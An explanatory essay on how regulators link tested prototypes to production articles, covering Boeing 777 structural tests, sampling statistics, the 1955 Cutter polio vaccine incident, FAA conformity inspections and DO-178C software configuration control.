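# Conformity between tested prototypes and production articles in regulated industries

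## Why a passed test does not by itself cover the product sold

A public authority usually has to approve an airliner, medicine, medical device or car before it goes on sale, and the approval depends largely on tests. The maker runs those tests on a small number of examples. Customers receive other examples, sometimes millions, made later and often on different machines. Conformity, the agreement between an article and its documented design, allows results from the tested examples to apply to the rest. Each of these industries has developed inspections, records and approvals to ensure conformity.

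On 14 January 1995, for example, Boeing tested one 777, a long-range airliner, to destruction by bending its wings upward in a rig until both snapped. The aircraft was the second off the assembly line, according to Boeing's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*. US certification rules require engineers to raise the forces to "ultimate load" and hold them there for at least three seconds, as the aviation reporter Dominic Gates explains. Ultimate load is 1.5 times "limit load", the highest load an aircraft would ever meet in normal flight. Aviation Week reported that the test took two and a half hours and bent each wing about 25 feet. The Columbian's *Boeing 777X’s fuselage tears open in test* gives the load at which the wings broke as 1.54 times limit load.

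Boeing had delivered more than 1,750 aircraft of the 777 family by December 2025, according to its *20 ways to say ‘thank you’ for 30 years of 777 flights* (2025). None of them went through that test, because it destroys the aircraft. The margin was also narrow, since a wing 3 percent weaker than the one tested would have broken just short of the required load. Shortfalls of about that size do occur. When Boeing later tested the 777X, the newest version of the aircraft, the structure failed at 1.48 times limit load.

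Durability testing of the 777 needed a separate airframe. From January 1995 to March 1997, a hundred computer-controlled actuators put it through the equivalent of 120,000 flights, or 60 years of service. Boeing (1997) described this airframe as structurally complete but without systems or interior, so it differed from every 777 that an airline has bought. Somebody had to judge whether that difference mattered, and for a test of metal fatigue it probably does not, because seats and wiring do little to hold an aircraft together.

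The production line has also changed since then. In the early years, mechanics assembled 777 fuselage sections in fixed jigs. According to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*, by the end of 2015 the company had switched to aligning parts with each other by features such as matching pilot holes, and robots drilled and filled some 50,000 fastener holes that workers had traditionally done by hand. In mid-2019 Boeing began replacing the robots in the forward and aft sections with drills that run along flexible tracks. A 777 built in 2020 was therefore made by a different process from the aircraft in the rig.

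### Four claims between the test and the product

A *test article* is the unit, batch or software build on which an applicant runs an approval test. A *production article* is a unit, batch or copy made for sale or use. (US aviation rules use "article" differently, to mean a material, part, component, process or appliance.) The documented design, called the *type design* in aviation, links the two. Under the US rules (eCFR, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*), the type design includes the drawings and specifications, the dimensions, materials and processes that determine structural strength, and any other data needed to judge "later products of the same type" by comparison.

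Inspectors compare the tested aircraft and the aircraft for sale with the same documents, so they don't have to compare the two directly. The tested aircraft may be scrap by the time the other is for sale. Some European procedures for other goods use a more direct comparison. According to ProductIP's *Conformity assessment modules*, an outside body examines a sample or the design, and the manufactured products must then match the approved sample.

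*Conformity* is agreement between an article and its documented design, while *compliance* is agreement between that design and the safety or performance rules. US rules require an applicant to determine separately that the aircraft complies with the airworthiness and environmental requirements and that its materials, parts and manufacturing processes conform to the type design. An aircraft can match its drawings exactly and still be unsafe if the drawings are bad. European product law uses "conformity" more loosely. The European Union's *Conformity assessment* describes a check that a product meets the rules, covering both the design and production phases.

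For the 1995 test to count for someone boarding a 777 today, four claims must all hold:

1. The test was sound.
2. The test article matched the documented design.
3. Each production article matches that design.
4. The article still matches the design in use.

Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for a gap in another, and small doubts add up. An engineer who is 95 percent sure of each claim can be only about 81 percent sure that all four claims are true, if the doubts are independent. Depending on how the doubts overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent.

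Suppose that only the test is at fault, because Boeing's engineers calculated the limit load a fifth too low. The wings would then have passed at 1.5 times the wrong figure, which is only 1.2 times the right one. Every 777 would match its drawings and the tested aircraft but have the same thin margin, and no factory inspection would reveal it. *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), a template for later EU product laws, addresses the general problem. When national authorities report a non-compliant product, they must indicate whether the product failed the requirements or the technical standard behind it had shortcomings. They can also order the withdrawal of a product that complies with the law but still endangers people.

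A mismatch between the test article and the design is harder to notice. The mechanics who build a test aircraft might fit a thicker spar, the main beam inside a wing, than the drawing calls for. If that wing passes, the factory then builds every later wing to the drawing, with a thinner spar that no one has loaded to the limit. Production inspectors compare those wings with the drawing and find nothing wrong. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order on type certification therefore makes the applicant responsible for identifying the test articles that will generate compliance data and for checking all of them for conformity. Taking the test article from the ordinary production line also helps. The 777-9 now in Boeing's fatigue rig was the fourth one produced and went there straight from the factory, according to Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026).

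A production fault can make a medicine differ from the version tested in its clinical trial. For example, a company may run the trial on good tablets and record the right recipe, but some years later a worn blender mixes the powder unevenly, and part of one batch contains half the intended dose. The trial result and the recipe are still correct, but the trial did not cover the tablets in that part of the batch. Uneven production of this kind affects only some units, whereas a deliberate design change affects every unit made after it.

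Finally, an article can match its design when it leaves the factory but not later. A tablet may lose part of its active ingredient in a hot storeroom. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug together with a stability protocol, a plan for continued testing for as long as the manufacturer makes the product, according to an FDA overview. Aircraft wear, corrode and undergo repairs. The most heavily used 777 in service has flown about 43,000 times since 1997, more than one design lifetime of 40,000 flights but well under the 120,000 in the fatigue test. That comparison is reassuring only if the aircraft's structure still matches the drawings. The FAA's procedures for certifying an airline include a conformity inspection, which the agency's *Aircraft Conformity* describes as a check that the airline's aircraft conforms to its type design.

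A failed claim removes the evidence that a product is safe, but it does not prove that the product is dangerous. US law classes any drug made outside the FDA's manufacturing rules as "adulterated", yet FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* says that such a drug may still meet its labelled specifications and that the agency usually advises patients not to interrupt their treatment. The remedy also depends on which claim failed. The US aviation rules that require a manufacturer to report on an unsafe product refer to a "manufacturing or design data defect". A manufacturing defect may be confined to the aircraft that one supplier or shift worked on, while a design data defect is present in every aircraft built from that data.

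### What the main approvals cover

The word "approved" covers different parts of this chain in different industries.

An aircraft *type certificate* is the authority's statement that an applicant has shown that a type design complies with the applicable requirements. The FAA issues it in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in the EU. It does not permit any particular aircraft to fly. Each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate for that, as the textbook chapter in GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness* points out.

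*Type approval*, or homologation, is an authority's approval of a design based on tests of representative examples. In the EU, national authorities grant it for cars; Germany's is the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (Federal Motor Transport Authority). The manufacturer can then register vehicles of that type in every member state without further testing. About 13 million passenger cars a year depend on type approval, according to *Type approval for vehicles*, a page by the German car industry association VDA.

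A US *drug approval* is the FDA's decision that a company may sell a particular medicine for a stated use, based on evidence that it is safe and effective. It covers more of the manufacturing than a type certificate does. FDA's *Drug Quality, Current Good Manufacturing Practice Inspections and Compliance* explains that the agency assesses the proposed manufacturing process and facility as part of the application.

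A *medical device clearance*, also from the FDA, is a finding that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the US market. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA instead requires full approval, which needs direct evidence that the device is safe and effective.

### Three ways to carry a result across

Regulators and manufacturers extend a test result to untested articles in three basic ways: proving identity, proving equivalence and controlling the process. All three assume that the test was sound. If the engineers had the limit load wrong in 1995, an exact copy of the aircraft would have the same fault.

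**Proving identity** means showing that the article in use is the tested article or an exact copy of it. Boeing cannot do this for a wing, because it broke the tested pair and no two wings are exactly alike. With software, anyone who has both the tested file and the installed file can compare them bit by bit. The European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) states that for software "the production phase plays a minor role". It still counts compiling, packaging and downloading as production, and rightly, since the wrong version can slip in at each step. Developers of AI models face the same problem, because they may test one set of weights (the learned numbers that largely determine a model's behaviour) and serve another.

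**Proving equivalence** requires the maker to acknowledge that the two articles differ and show that the difference is too small to matter. Boeing did this when it changed how it joined 777 fuselages. From 2013 it assembled an aft fuselage more than a dozen times by the new method and put one through 120,000 simulated flights, the same number as in the original test. Boeing said it found no problem with the assembly process. It did not build and fatigue-test a whole new aircraft, so the argument also depends on an engineering judgement that the aft section was the right piece to test. Every equivalence argument depends on similar judgements. Someone must choose which properties to compare and decide how large a difference is acceptable, and the decision provides little assurance if they make it after seeing the results.

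**Controlling the process** means focusing on how articles are made rather than on the articles themselves. If the same materials go through the same steps under the same checks, a manufacturer can reasonably expect the same product. The FDA relies on this method because testing the output is not enough on its own. In its example, a manufacturer tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Testing destroys the tablets, so the manufacturer cannot test the whole batch and still have tablets to sell.

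A sample of 100 tablets will usually catch a widespread defect but can easily miss a rare one. If a fraction *p* of the tablets is bad and the company picks its sample at random, the chance that all 100 are good is (1 − *p*)^100. If 1 percent of the batch is bad, or 20,000 tablets, that chance is about 37 percent. Even with 60,000 bad tablets, the company would miss them all about one time in twenty.

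Manufacturers therefore have to get most of their assurance earlier, from sound raw materials, calibrated equipment, trained staff and reproducible steps. The European decision of 2008 similarly requires makers of many other goods to have procedures that keep series production in conformity. Evidence of these measures consists largely of the factory's own records, which staff write every day and outside inspectors see only occasionally.

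## Changed designs and uneven production as separate causes of mismatch

A product on sale can differ from the tested prototype because the design changed after the test, or because the factory builds an unchanged design inconsistently. An engineer who mistakes one cause for the other will probably fix the wrong problem.

A *design change* is a deliberate alteration of the documented design, such as a new drawing for a thinner bracket or Boeing's addition of MCAS, a flight-control function, to the 737 MAX. *Manufacturing variation* is the difference between units made to the same documented design. Drawings allow for it with tolerances, the limits for each dimension. A bracket within those limits conforms even if it differs slightly from another.

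### Two causes with the same failure rate

Suppose a part must hold 100 units of load. Parts made to the tested design hold 110 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4. If their strengths are normally distributed, 0.6 percent of them fail, because 100 is 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

An engineer then redesigns the part to save weight, and the average falls to 104. Or the drawing stays the same, but sloppy production raises the standard deviation to 10. In either case, 100 is one standard deviation below the average, and 15.9 percent of parts fail.

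| Situation | Average strength | Standard deviation | Parts that fail below 100 | Parts that fail below 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested design | 110 | 4 | 0.6% | almost none |
| Weaker redesign | 104 | 4 | 15.9% | 0.02% |
| Sloppy production | 110 | 10 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

One part picked at random would still pass about 84 percent of the time in either case, so a single good prototype provides little information. Although the failure rates are equal, uneven production is more dangerous because it yields about a hundred times as many parts that break below 90 units as the changed design does.

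To detect the redesign, engineers should load several new parts until they break and record the strength of each. The average of five parts has a standard deviation of only about 1.8, so a drop in average strength from 110 to 104 would be easy to see. They can test any well-made parts, because the redesign makes all of them weaker.

The same retest would miss sloppy production. If a skilled workshop built five more prototypes to the unchanged drawing, they would again average about 110 with little spread. Detecting the problem requires breaking parts taken from the production line. Twenty random parts from the sloppy line would usually show a standard deviation between 7 and 13, well above the original 4. This test would also expose a weak redesign, but only after the factory had started making it.

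The remedies also differ, since the redesign needs more strength and the sloppy line needs better tools, training or materials. To bring the redesign back to a 0.6 percent failure rate through careful production alone, the factory would have to cut the standard deviation from 4 to 1.6. To make up for the sloppy line through design alone, engineers would have to raise the average strength to 125.

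### What a clean sample proves

Inspectors can also run the calculation for the 100 tablets in reverse, starting from the share of bad units they are willing to risk and working out how many units to test. Sampling plans for series-built cars use similar reasoning. One common plan is to test 59 random units and accept the lot only if none fails. If 5 percent of a large lot is bad, the chance that all 59 units are good is 0.95^59, or about 4.8 percent, and the chance is smaller if more of the lot is bad. A sample with no failures therefore gives 95 percent confidence that less than 5 percent of the lot is bad. Testing 58 units would not be quite enough, because the chance would be 5.1 percent.

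The 95 percent means that an inspector who uses the plan will accept at most about one in twenty of the lots in which 5 percent or more of the units are bad. It is not the chance that a particular lot is good, which also depends on how often the factory makes bad lots.

Stricter limits need far larger samples. To show with the same confidence that less than 1 percent of units are bad, an inspector must test 299 units without a failure, and to show it for 0.1 percent, 2,995. The 59-part plan would pass the sloppy line only about once in 27,000 tries. However, it would also reject the original, healthy line about three times in ten, because 0.6 percent of that line's parts fail and a sample of 59 will often include at least one of them.

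All of this assumes a random sample. If the 59 units all come from one morning's work, the result covers that morning.

### The Cutter incident

In 1955, uneven production of a new polio vaccine paralysed well over a hundred Americans. According to AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026), Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh had developed the vaccine by growing poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and killing it with formaldehyde. The treatment left little room for error. Time's *Cutter Verdict* explained that too little formaldehyde or too short a treatment could leave live virus, and too much of either could make the vaccine useless.

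The large 1954 field trial used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, although Cutter Laboratories, Wyeth and Pitman-Moore had also produced lots that passed the tests. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity behind the trial, chose the two largest producers to reduce variation between manufacturers, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control each tested the trial vaccine for safety. Four of the first six lots failed either the government's tests or the manufacturer's, and the foundation's advisers delayed the trial by four weeks. The vaccine children eventually received was safe. Time reported more than 400,000 inoculations and 71 later cases of paralytic polio, none of them attributable to the vaccine.

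The government licensed six manufacturers on 12 April 1955, the day the trial results came out. It had already dealt sensibly with one design change. A preservative in the trial vaccine had turned out to weaken it, and the Laboratory of Biologics Control regarded vaccine made without it as technically a different product. The laboratory asked for new data, and results from 6,000 children indicated that the changed vaccine was safe and potent.

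That check could not have found uneven production. Among people who received Cutter's vaccine, the Public Health Service later recorded 17 polio cases per 100,000 within a month. At that rate, about one case would be expected among 6,000 children.

The checks on individual lots were weaker than they had been in the trial. Officials released most commercial lots after reading the manufacturers' records. The government laboratory completed its own tissue culture tests for live virus on only about half the lots, and monkey tests on six. The records also left out the lots that a company had discarded. Investigators later learned that live virus had often turned up after the formaldehyde should have killed it all. If the tests sometimes missed live virus, a company that discarded many lots had probably released some bad ones too.

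A lot could contain many infectious doses even if every sampled dose tested clean. If a laboratory had tested 59 random doses from a lot of 43,000 and found no live virus, it could have been 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the doses were infectious. That limit would still allow for more than 2,000 infectious doses.

On 25 April the Public Health Service learned of a Chicago child who had become paralysed about a week after an injection of Cutter vaccine. Reports of five cases in California followed the next day. The Surgeon General asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine on 27 April, and on 7 May he recommended a pause in all polio vaccination. The injections appeared to be the cause, because in 43 of 55 cases with complete records, paralysis began in the limb that had received the vaccine, much as it did in monkeys injected with live virus.

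Cutter's lots differed widely from one another. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall's *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* found no cases linked to one lot after 34,000 inoculations. Five others had between 11 and 15 cases per 100,000 inoculations, including cases among contacts. Two lots that investigators often could not tell apart had 152 between them. According to Time's summary, the official report on Cutter that August concluded that six of 17 lots had contained infective amounts of live virus. Laboratories isolated it from three of the six.

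Counts of the harm also differ. By late October 1955 Langmuir and colleagues had accepted 204 cases, 158 of them paralytic, and 11 deaths. Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine; 105 were family contacts and 20 were other people in the community. Those figures were provisional, and CDC's *Historical Vaccine Concerns* puts the total at more than 250 cases. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) report 164 people severely paralysed and 10 deaths in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The publisher's summary of Offit's history, *The Cutter incident* (2007), gives 200 people permanently paralysed and 10 deaths.

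The number of infections is much less certain, because most people who catch polio have mild symptoms or none. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* gives an estimate of 200,000, and *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* gives 220,000. But Dhawan and colleagues describe the 220,000 as people exposed to the virus, including 100,000 household contacts, and estimate that about 120,000 doses were contaminated. It is safer to read the figure as exposures, because not everyone exposed to the virus becomes infected.

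In May 1955 the Public Health Service revised the testing rules to require uniform sampling and more tests at two critical points in production. At one of these points, manufacturers tested vaccine in its final containers to catch contamination after the bulk vaccine had passed. Manufacturers had previously tested small samples, but now had to run numerous tests on large batches and send samples of every batch to government laboratories. By July six government scientists were working in the six manufacturers' plants. Langmuir and colleagues reported that November that they had found no evidence against any lot released and used under the new standards.

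### Cases that are hard to classify

Some mismatches have features of both causes. A supplier might switch to a cheaper alloy without telling the aircraft maker. The switch is deliberate and affects every later part, as a redesign would, but the aircraft maker's drawing has not changed. If the drawing names the alloy, the new parts do not conform, and a chemical test on delivery should reveal the switch. If the drawing gives only dimensions, the new parts conform. They still need the same retest as a redesign, but the aircraft maker does not know to order one. Buyers can reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to report changes under their contracts and by occasionally testing the strength of delivered parts.

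If a mechanic on the production line drills a hole in the wrong place and an engineer approves a larger bolt, the engineer has in effect changed the design of that one aircraft. Random sampling would almost certainly miss the change, and repeating the full approval test would be excessive. The sensible remedy is a calculation for that repair and a permanent record of it. Without approval or a record, the aircraft may not match its design, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door plug in flight in 2024.

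*Process drift* is a gradual shift in what a factory produces, without any decision to change the product. A cutting tool might wear until the average strength of the part in the earlier example falls from 110 to 104. This is manufacturing variation because the drawing hasn't changed, but the parts end up as weak as those of the redesign. Inspectors can easily miss the drift if they compare each batch only with the previous one. They need to compare each batch with the original test results, and to measure strength as well as count failures. When the average has fallen to 107, only 4 percent of parts fail, and a sample of 59 would contain no failures about one time in eleven. The average strength of 25 parts would show the drop clearly.

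Polio vaccine production may have drifted in this way. In May 1955 the director of the National Institutes of Health reported that two manufacturers had recently had trouble getting consistent results, even though a long run of earlier lots had met every requirement. He did not identify a cause, so the problem may instead have come from a change that nobody noticed.

Mismatches in biological products are the hardest to classify. A vaccine grown in living cells is too complex for any set of tests to describe completely, so its specification includes steps in its manufacture. Changing one of those steps changes the design, even if the finished vaccine passes the same tests. The change can also make production more uneven. A retest of a few carefully made lots may miss this unevenness, and then only continued lot testing will find it.

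Cutter's switch to glass filters may be an example. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's 2006 review of Offit's book, lists the switch, which seemed trivial at the time, among several causes of the disaster, along with insensitive tests and a very virulent strain of virus. Filtering before the formaldehyde treatment matters because clumps of cell debris can shield virus from the chemical. In *Effect of Filtration Procedures on Immunogenic Activity and Safety*, Goldblum, Mercado and colleagues at Israel's Ministry of Health found that glass filters were inadequate for producing safe vaccine and that Seitz filters were essential. Their result makes the explanation plausible, but it comes from a different plant, and the official investigators in 1955 could not establish exactly why the virus had survived.

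If the approved process specified the filter, the switch was a design change and should have led to new tests. If the process left the choice open, Cutter could have followed it exactly and still made dangerous vaccine. Treanor writes that the company followed all the available guidelines and released only lots that had passed the recommended tests. A jury found Cutter liable for the harm but not negligent. By 1996, federal regulations (21 CFR 630) required manufacturers to filter or clarify the virus within 72 hours before inactivation, by a method as efficient as a specified Seitz filter pad.

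## Showing that the aircraft under test matches its design

A wing can pass its strength test because the workshop built it stronger than the drawing requires. Factory inspectors would not notice this later, since they compare each new wing with the drawing, not with the wing that passed. US rules therefore require a *conformity inspection* before the test to check that the test article matches its design. The company applying for the type certificate inspects the whole article. The FAA, or somebody acting for it, then checks part of that work. Manufacturers' associations want to replace this repeat inspection.

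### What the regulations require

Section 21.33 of the US aviation regulations, set out in eCFR's *Inspection and tests*, requires an applicant to show that an aircraft, engine, propeller or part matches its type design in materials, parts, manufacturing processes and assembly before presenting it to the FAA for a test. The applicant can show compliance with the airworthiness requirements later, because the test is often how it does so. The applicant also may not change the article between showing that it conforms and presenting it for the test. Otherwise, mechanics could reinforce a weak bracket after the conformity inspection. The FAA can authorise exceptions to both rules.

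Section 21.53, *Statement of conformity* (eCFR), also requires the applicant to submit a written declaration for every aircraft or part it presents for tests. The declaration must state that the applicant has followed the rules on prior inspection and later changes.

Section 21.35 covers flight tests. *Type Certification* (Order 8110.4C, 2023), which sets out the FAA's procedures for approving new designs, explains how the agency applies the section. The applicant normally flies the tests first and reports the results. FAA pilots then repeat some of them to validate the whole set. They may fly alongside the applicant's pilots when a test is low-risk or impractical to repeat, such as stopping a heavy aircraft at the limit of its brakes. Conformity matters here for the crew's safety as well as for the evidence, because an aircraft that differs from its drawings may not behave as the pilots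 expect.

Companies often fly a prototype long before its official inspection. The FAA may still accept data from those flights if the prototype was essentially identical to the aircraft that later passed inspection and nobody made significant changes in between. An applicant who kept poor records of the early flights will struggle to show that either condition was met.

### One part from workshop to test

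Four FAA forms carry most of the information.

| Form | Who fills it in | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of Conformity (8130-9) | Applicant | Declaration that the article matches the proposed design |
| Request for Conformity (8120-10) | FAA engineer or authorised designee | What to inspect, and against which drawing |
| Conformity Inspection Record (8100-1) | FAA inspector or authorised designee | Results, including every discrepancy |
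| Type Inspection Authorization (8110-1) | FAA certification office | Permission for official flight tests, with instructions for the inspections they need |

Suppose a company is building a wing that it will break in a test rig. The drawing specifies an aluminium spar with a wall 5.0 ± 0.2 mm thick.

The company's own inspectors check everything about the spar. They trace the metal back to its supplier, measure the dimensions and confirm that the workshop followed written instructions for steps such as heat treatment. The FAA tells its staff to reject instructions containing terms such as "adequate", "as required" or "room temperature", because two workers could interpret them differently. Someone in a responsible position in the company's manufacturing organisation then signs the statement of conformity. If a supplier made the spar, the company can send a representative to inspect it or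 appoint an agent at the supplier in writing.

Meanwhile, an FAA engineer decides that the thickness of the spar could affect the test result and requests an inspection. The FAA's request form has a space for the revision and date of the design data, so that the inspector doesn't measure the spar against an outdated drawing. The engineer can add special instructions, such as measuring the spar wall at six points along its length.

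The FAA inspector normally reviews the company's inspection records and watches its staff remeasure the critical features, rather than repeating the whole inspection. The FAA also wants inspectors to ask whether the factory could reproduce the workmanship and whether someone could make the part from the drawing alone. These questions can reveal that a skilled mechanic finished the prototype by hand to a standard the production line will not reach.

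If the wall is 5.5 mm thick, the inspector records a discrepancy and can ask the company to inspect the whole part again. The company must then correct the part, change the design or send the case to material review, its procedure for deciding what to do with parts that don't conform. If the reviewers want to use the spar as it is, FAA engineers must evaluate that decision. In the order, a *deviation* is a mismatch that somebody has found and accepted in this way.

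### Whether a deviation spoils the test

Whether the engineer can accept the thick spar depends on how the extra metal affects the result. If strength rises in proportion to thickness and the wing breaks at 1.54 times limit load, as the 777's did in 1995, then with the 5.0 mm spar in the drawing it would have broken at 1.40 times, below the required 1.5. Passing the test therefore wouldn't show that the wing in the drawing is strong enough. The company can fit a new spar before the test, or it can change the drawing to 5.5 mm and carry the extra weight in every aircraft it builds.

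A spar that was too thin would be easier to accept in a structural test. If a wing with a 4.6 mm spar passed, one with a thicker spar should pass too, as long as the extra metal did not shift the load onto a weaker part. In an aircraft that will fly, a thin spar could be harder to accept, because it could endanger the crew even though it would hardly affect a measurement of stalling speed. For this reason, the FAA strongly recommends that companies clearly mark parts meant for structural tests when they are building flying prototypes at the same time. Parts that have carried more than limit load need permanent marks to keep them out of aircraft for sale.

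A spar can also conform to the drawing and still give a misleading test result. Suppose that spars measuring 4.8 mm and 5.2 mm are both within tolerance. If a wing with the thicker spar broke at 1.54 times limit load, a wing with the thinner one would break at about 1.42. The FAA allows an engineer who is worried about such a bias to ask the inspector to look into it, but an engineer who doesn't think to ask will receive a clean inspection record. To make sure a test article is representative, somebody therefore has to consider where in the permitted range it lies, as well as whether it conforms.

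After the test, the applicant must put every change the test made necessary into the final design and the production drawings. If inspectors had to work from sketches because the final drawings did not yet exist, they may need to inspect the first production article completely, unless the applicant can show that the production drawings include everything in the sketches. A separate FAA approval covers the factory's ability to keep building to those drawings.

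### How engineers and inspectors divide the work

FAA engineers decide whether a design complies with the rules, which features of a test article matter, and whether a deviation is acceptable. Manufacturing inspectors decide whether the article matches its documents, including the version numbers of any software. They may not start a conformity inspection without proper paperwork. Inspectors and engineers must also judge together whether the factory can produce the design consistently.

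This division means that the inspector who measures the spar does not have to decide whether an extra half millimetre matters, and the engineer who decides has a written measurement from somebody else. Its weakness is that an inspector may not look closely at a feature the engineer failed to mention. The FAA partly addresses this by telling inspectors to watch for questionable design features and raise them with the engineers as soon as possible.

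Inspectors can do less when they trust the company. With a newcomer, they may need to verify several of its inspections before they rely on its staff. With an experienced company that has a good quality system, they can sample products and records, using a recognised standard that gives at least 90 percent confidence. At that level, an inspector would need 45 items without a fault to rule out a defect rate of 5 percent, compared with 59 at the 95 percent confidence used in the earlier sampling example.

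Much of this work is done by *designees*, private individuals whom the FAA authorises to act for it and who may work for the applicant. The FAA acknowledges that heavy workloads limit its own staff to a small fraction of certification activities. If the FAA and the applicant agree in advance, one of the applicant's designees can write the request and another can carry out the inspection, without an FAA engineer reviewing the request first. Under the FAA's guide to the request form, an authorised engineering designee may also decide what to do about a mismatch, and may reapprove the drawing to remove it. Reapproving the drawing can be sound, provided the factory then builds to the new version, but the designee who makes the decision may depend on the applicant for a salary.

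### The dispute over inspecting twice

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) and the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) want the FAA to accept an alternative to its repeat inspection. In *Conformity Inspections for Type Certification Programs*, an undated proposal to an FAA advisory committee, they call this inspection redundant because applicants must already inspect everything themselves. They point out that sections 21.33 and 21.53 allow the FAA to inspect but do not require it to. The requirement comes from custom and Order 8110.4C, so the agency could drop it without changing the regulations.

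The associations propose letting a company rely on *configuration management*, which means identifying every item in a product, controlling changes to it and recording which version is which. A single database would link each test plan to the exact article and the schedule. They complain that different tests on the same article now often need separate requests, which staff track by hand or in spreadsheets. According to GAMA and AIA, the European and Canadian authorities accept a configuration management system they have approved and do not require a second check.

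GAMA and AIA take their cost estimates from a 2013 report on small aeroplanes by a committee of industry and FAA representatives. The committee's working group agreed unanimously that the FAA conformity process was the "number one cost driver in certification". GAMA and AIA estimate that replacing it would save each applicant the work of two to eight full-time staff, as well as travel costs of $40,000 a year in quiet periods and up to $200,000 a month at the peak of a programme. They also say that delays while a company waits for an inspection can cost more than $100,000 a day.

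The last figure is plausible as an upper limit. When a designee cannot receive a request directly, the order allows two business days for sending the approved form to the inspection office and four more for passing it on. If the whole programme stopped for those six days, the delay would cost $600,000 before the inspection began. A company that plans its inspections early can avoid much of this cost, since other work can continue while the form is in transit.

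The repeat inspection may still be worthwhile, even though it is the largest cost in certification. That depends on how many mismatches the FAA's inspectors and designees find after the applicant has declared an article correct, and GAMA and AIA give no figure for this. They also don't compare how often test articles turn out to be wrong in Europe, Canada and the United States. The foreign examples therefore show that regulators can run a certification system without the repeat inspection, but not that dropping it has no drawbacks. The foreign authorities also have to examine and approve each company's system, which is a form of outside check.

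A second inspector is most useful when their mistakes are independent of the first inspector's. Suppose that a company's inspectors miss 10 out of every 100 mismatches in critical features, and that an FAA inspector checking the same features would miss 30. If their mistakes are independent, only three mismatches get past both. If both rely on the same faulty gauge or the same wrong database entry, all 10 may get through, and the second inspection adds cost without catching any of them. Similarly, a configuration management system can show which spar the mechanics should have fitted, but somebody still has to look at the wing to find out which one they did fit.

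An applicant that loses $100,000 for each day of delay also has a reason to overlook a doubtful part, so the associations' own figure supports having someone else inspect the aircraft. That argument is weaker when the inspector is a designee on the applicant's payroll. It is strongest for inexperienced companies and for features that could change a test result, where an undetected mismatch could affect every aircraft built afterwards. The case for filling in a new form each time the same unchanged article goes to another test is much weaker.

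The FAA has accepted part of the industry's argument. In *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification* (2017), the agency joined GAMA, AIA and the Aircraft Electronics Association in planning for its staff to have "progressively less direct involvement" in applicants' compliance work as applicants demonstrated competence. At least one company, Honda Aircraft, has sought an exception that would let it use its electronic manufacturing records instead of the conformity paperwork. The FAA replied in November 2021, but its public list of memos does not give the outcome.

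The agency does not appear to have abandoned the repeat inspection in 2025 or 2026. Section 21.33 still had its 2009 wording in August 2026. Change 7, the October 2023 revision of Order 8110.4C, updated FAA office names and made minor editorial corrections. The order seems to remain in force, because FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2026), a March notice, describes an earlier notice as a supplement to it. But reform is still under discussion. GAMA's *Certification Publications* lists an independent study of the future of type certification that the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, produced in November 2025.

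## Tying avionics approval to an exact software build

Manufacturers can feasibly prove that the software in an aircraft's *avionics*, its electronic systems, is identical to the software that was tested, which is impossible for a wing. It is much harder to show that the software does everything its design says.

The accepted standard for airborne software is DO-178C. The US organisation RTCA published the first version in 1981 and the current one in 2011, according to its *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard but lets companies show compliance in other ways. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also allows alternatives if they are equally safe and EASA approves them.

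### What the approval covers

The type design of software includes the product itself as well as the documents that describe it. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), also known as Order 8110.49A, it contains at least six things:

- the software requirements
- a description of the design
- the source code that programmers write
- the executable code that the computer runs
- an index of the configuration
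- a summary of the work done to meet the standard

A company that installs a different executable has departed from the approved design, even if it built that executable from the same source code.

Avionics developers track versions of their software and its documents through configuration management. Each item they control separately, such as a source file or a test procedure, is a *configuration item* with its own name and version. A *baseline* is an approved set of particular versions, for example version 7 of the requirements with version 12 of a source file. Once a baseline is approved, programmers can change its items only through a formal procedure. Test results apply only to the baseline that engineers tested.

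The Software Configuration Index identifies everything in one software product. Under DO-178C, it also gives instructions for building the software and loading it into the aircraft's hardware, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers.

A compiler, the program that translates source code into an executable file of machine instructions, can produce different instructions from the same source if its version or settings change. Developers therefore keep a second index that identifies the tools and computers they used, so that others can recreate them. Quality staff must also establish that the developers can rebuild the executable from the archived source code, and according to the FAA guide, an agency engineer would typically choose to watch the rebuild. If the rebuilt file differs from the approved one, the archive or the record of the tools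 may be incomplete, although some compilers cause harmless differences by writing the date into the file.

A part number identifies the intended software but can't be used to detect a file damaged during loading. Engineers detect such damage with an integrity check such as a *cyclic redundancy check*, or CRC. A program treats the file as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. In ordinary arithmetic, 1,234,567 divided by 97 leaves 48. Changing one digit to give 1,237,567 changes the remainder to 41. A real CRC uses binary division without carrying. With the common 32-bit version, a randomly garbled file has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of producing the same remainder as the correct file.

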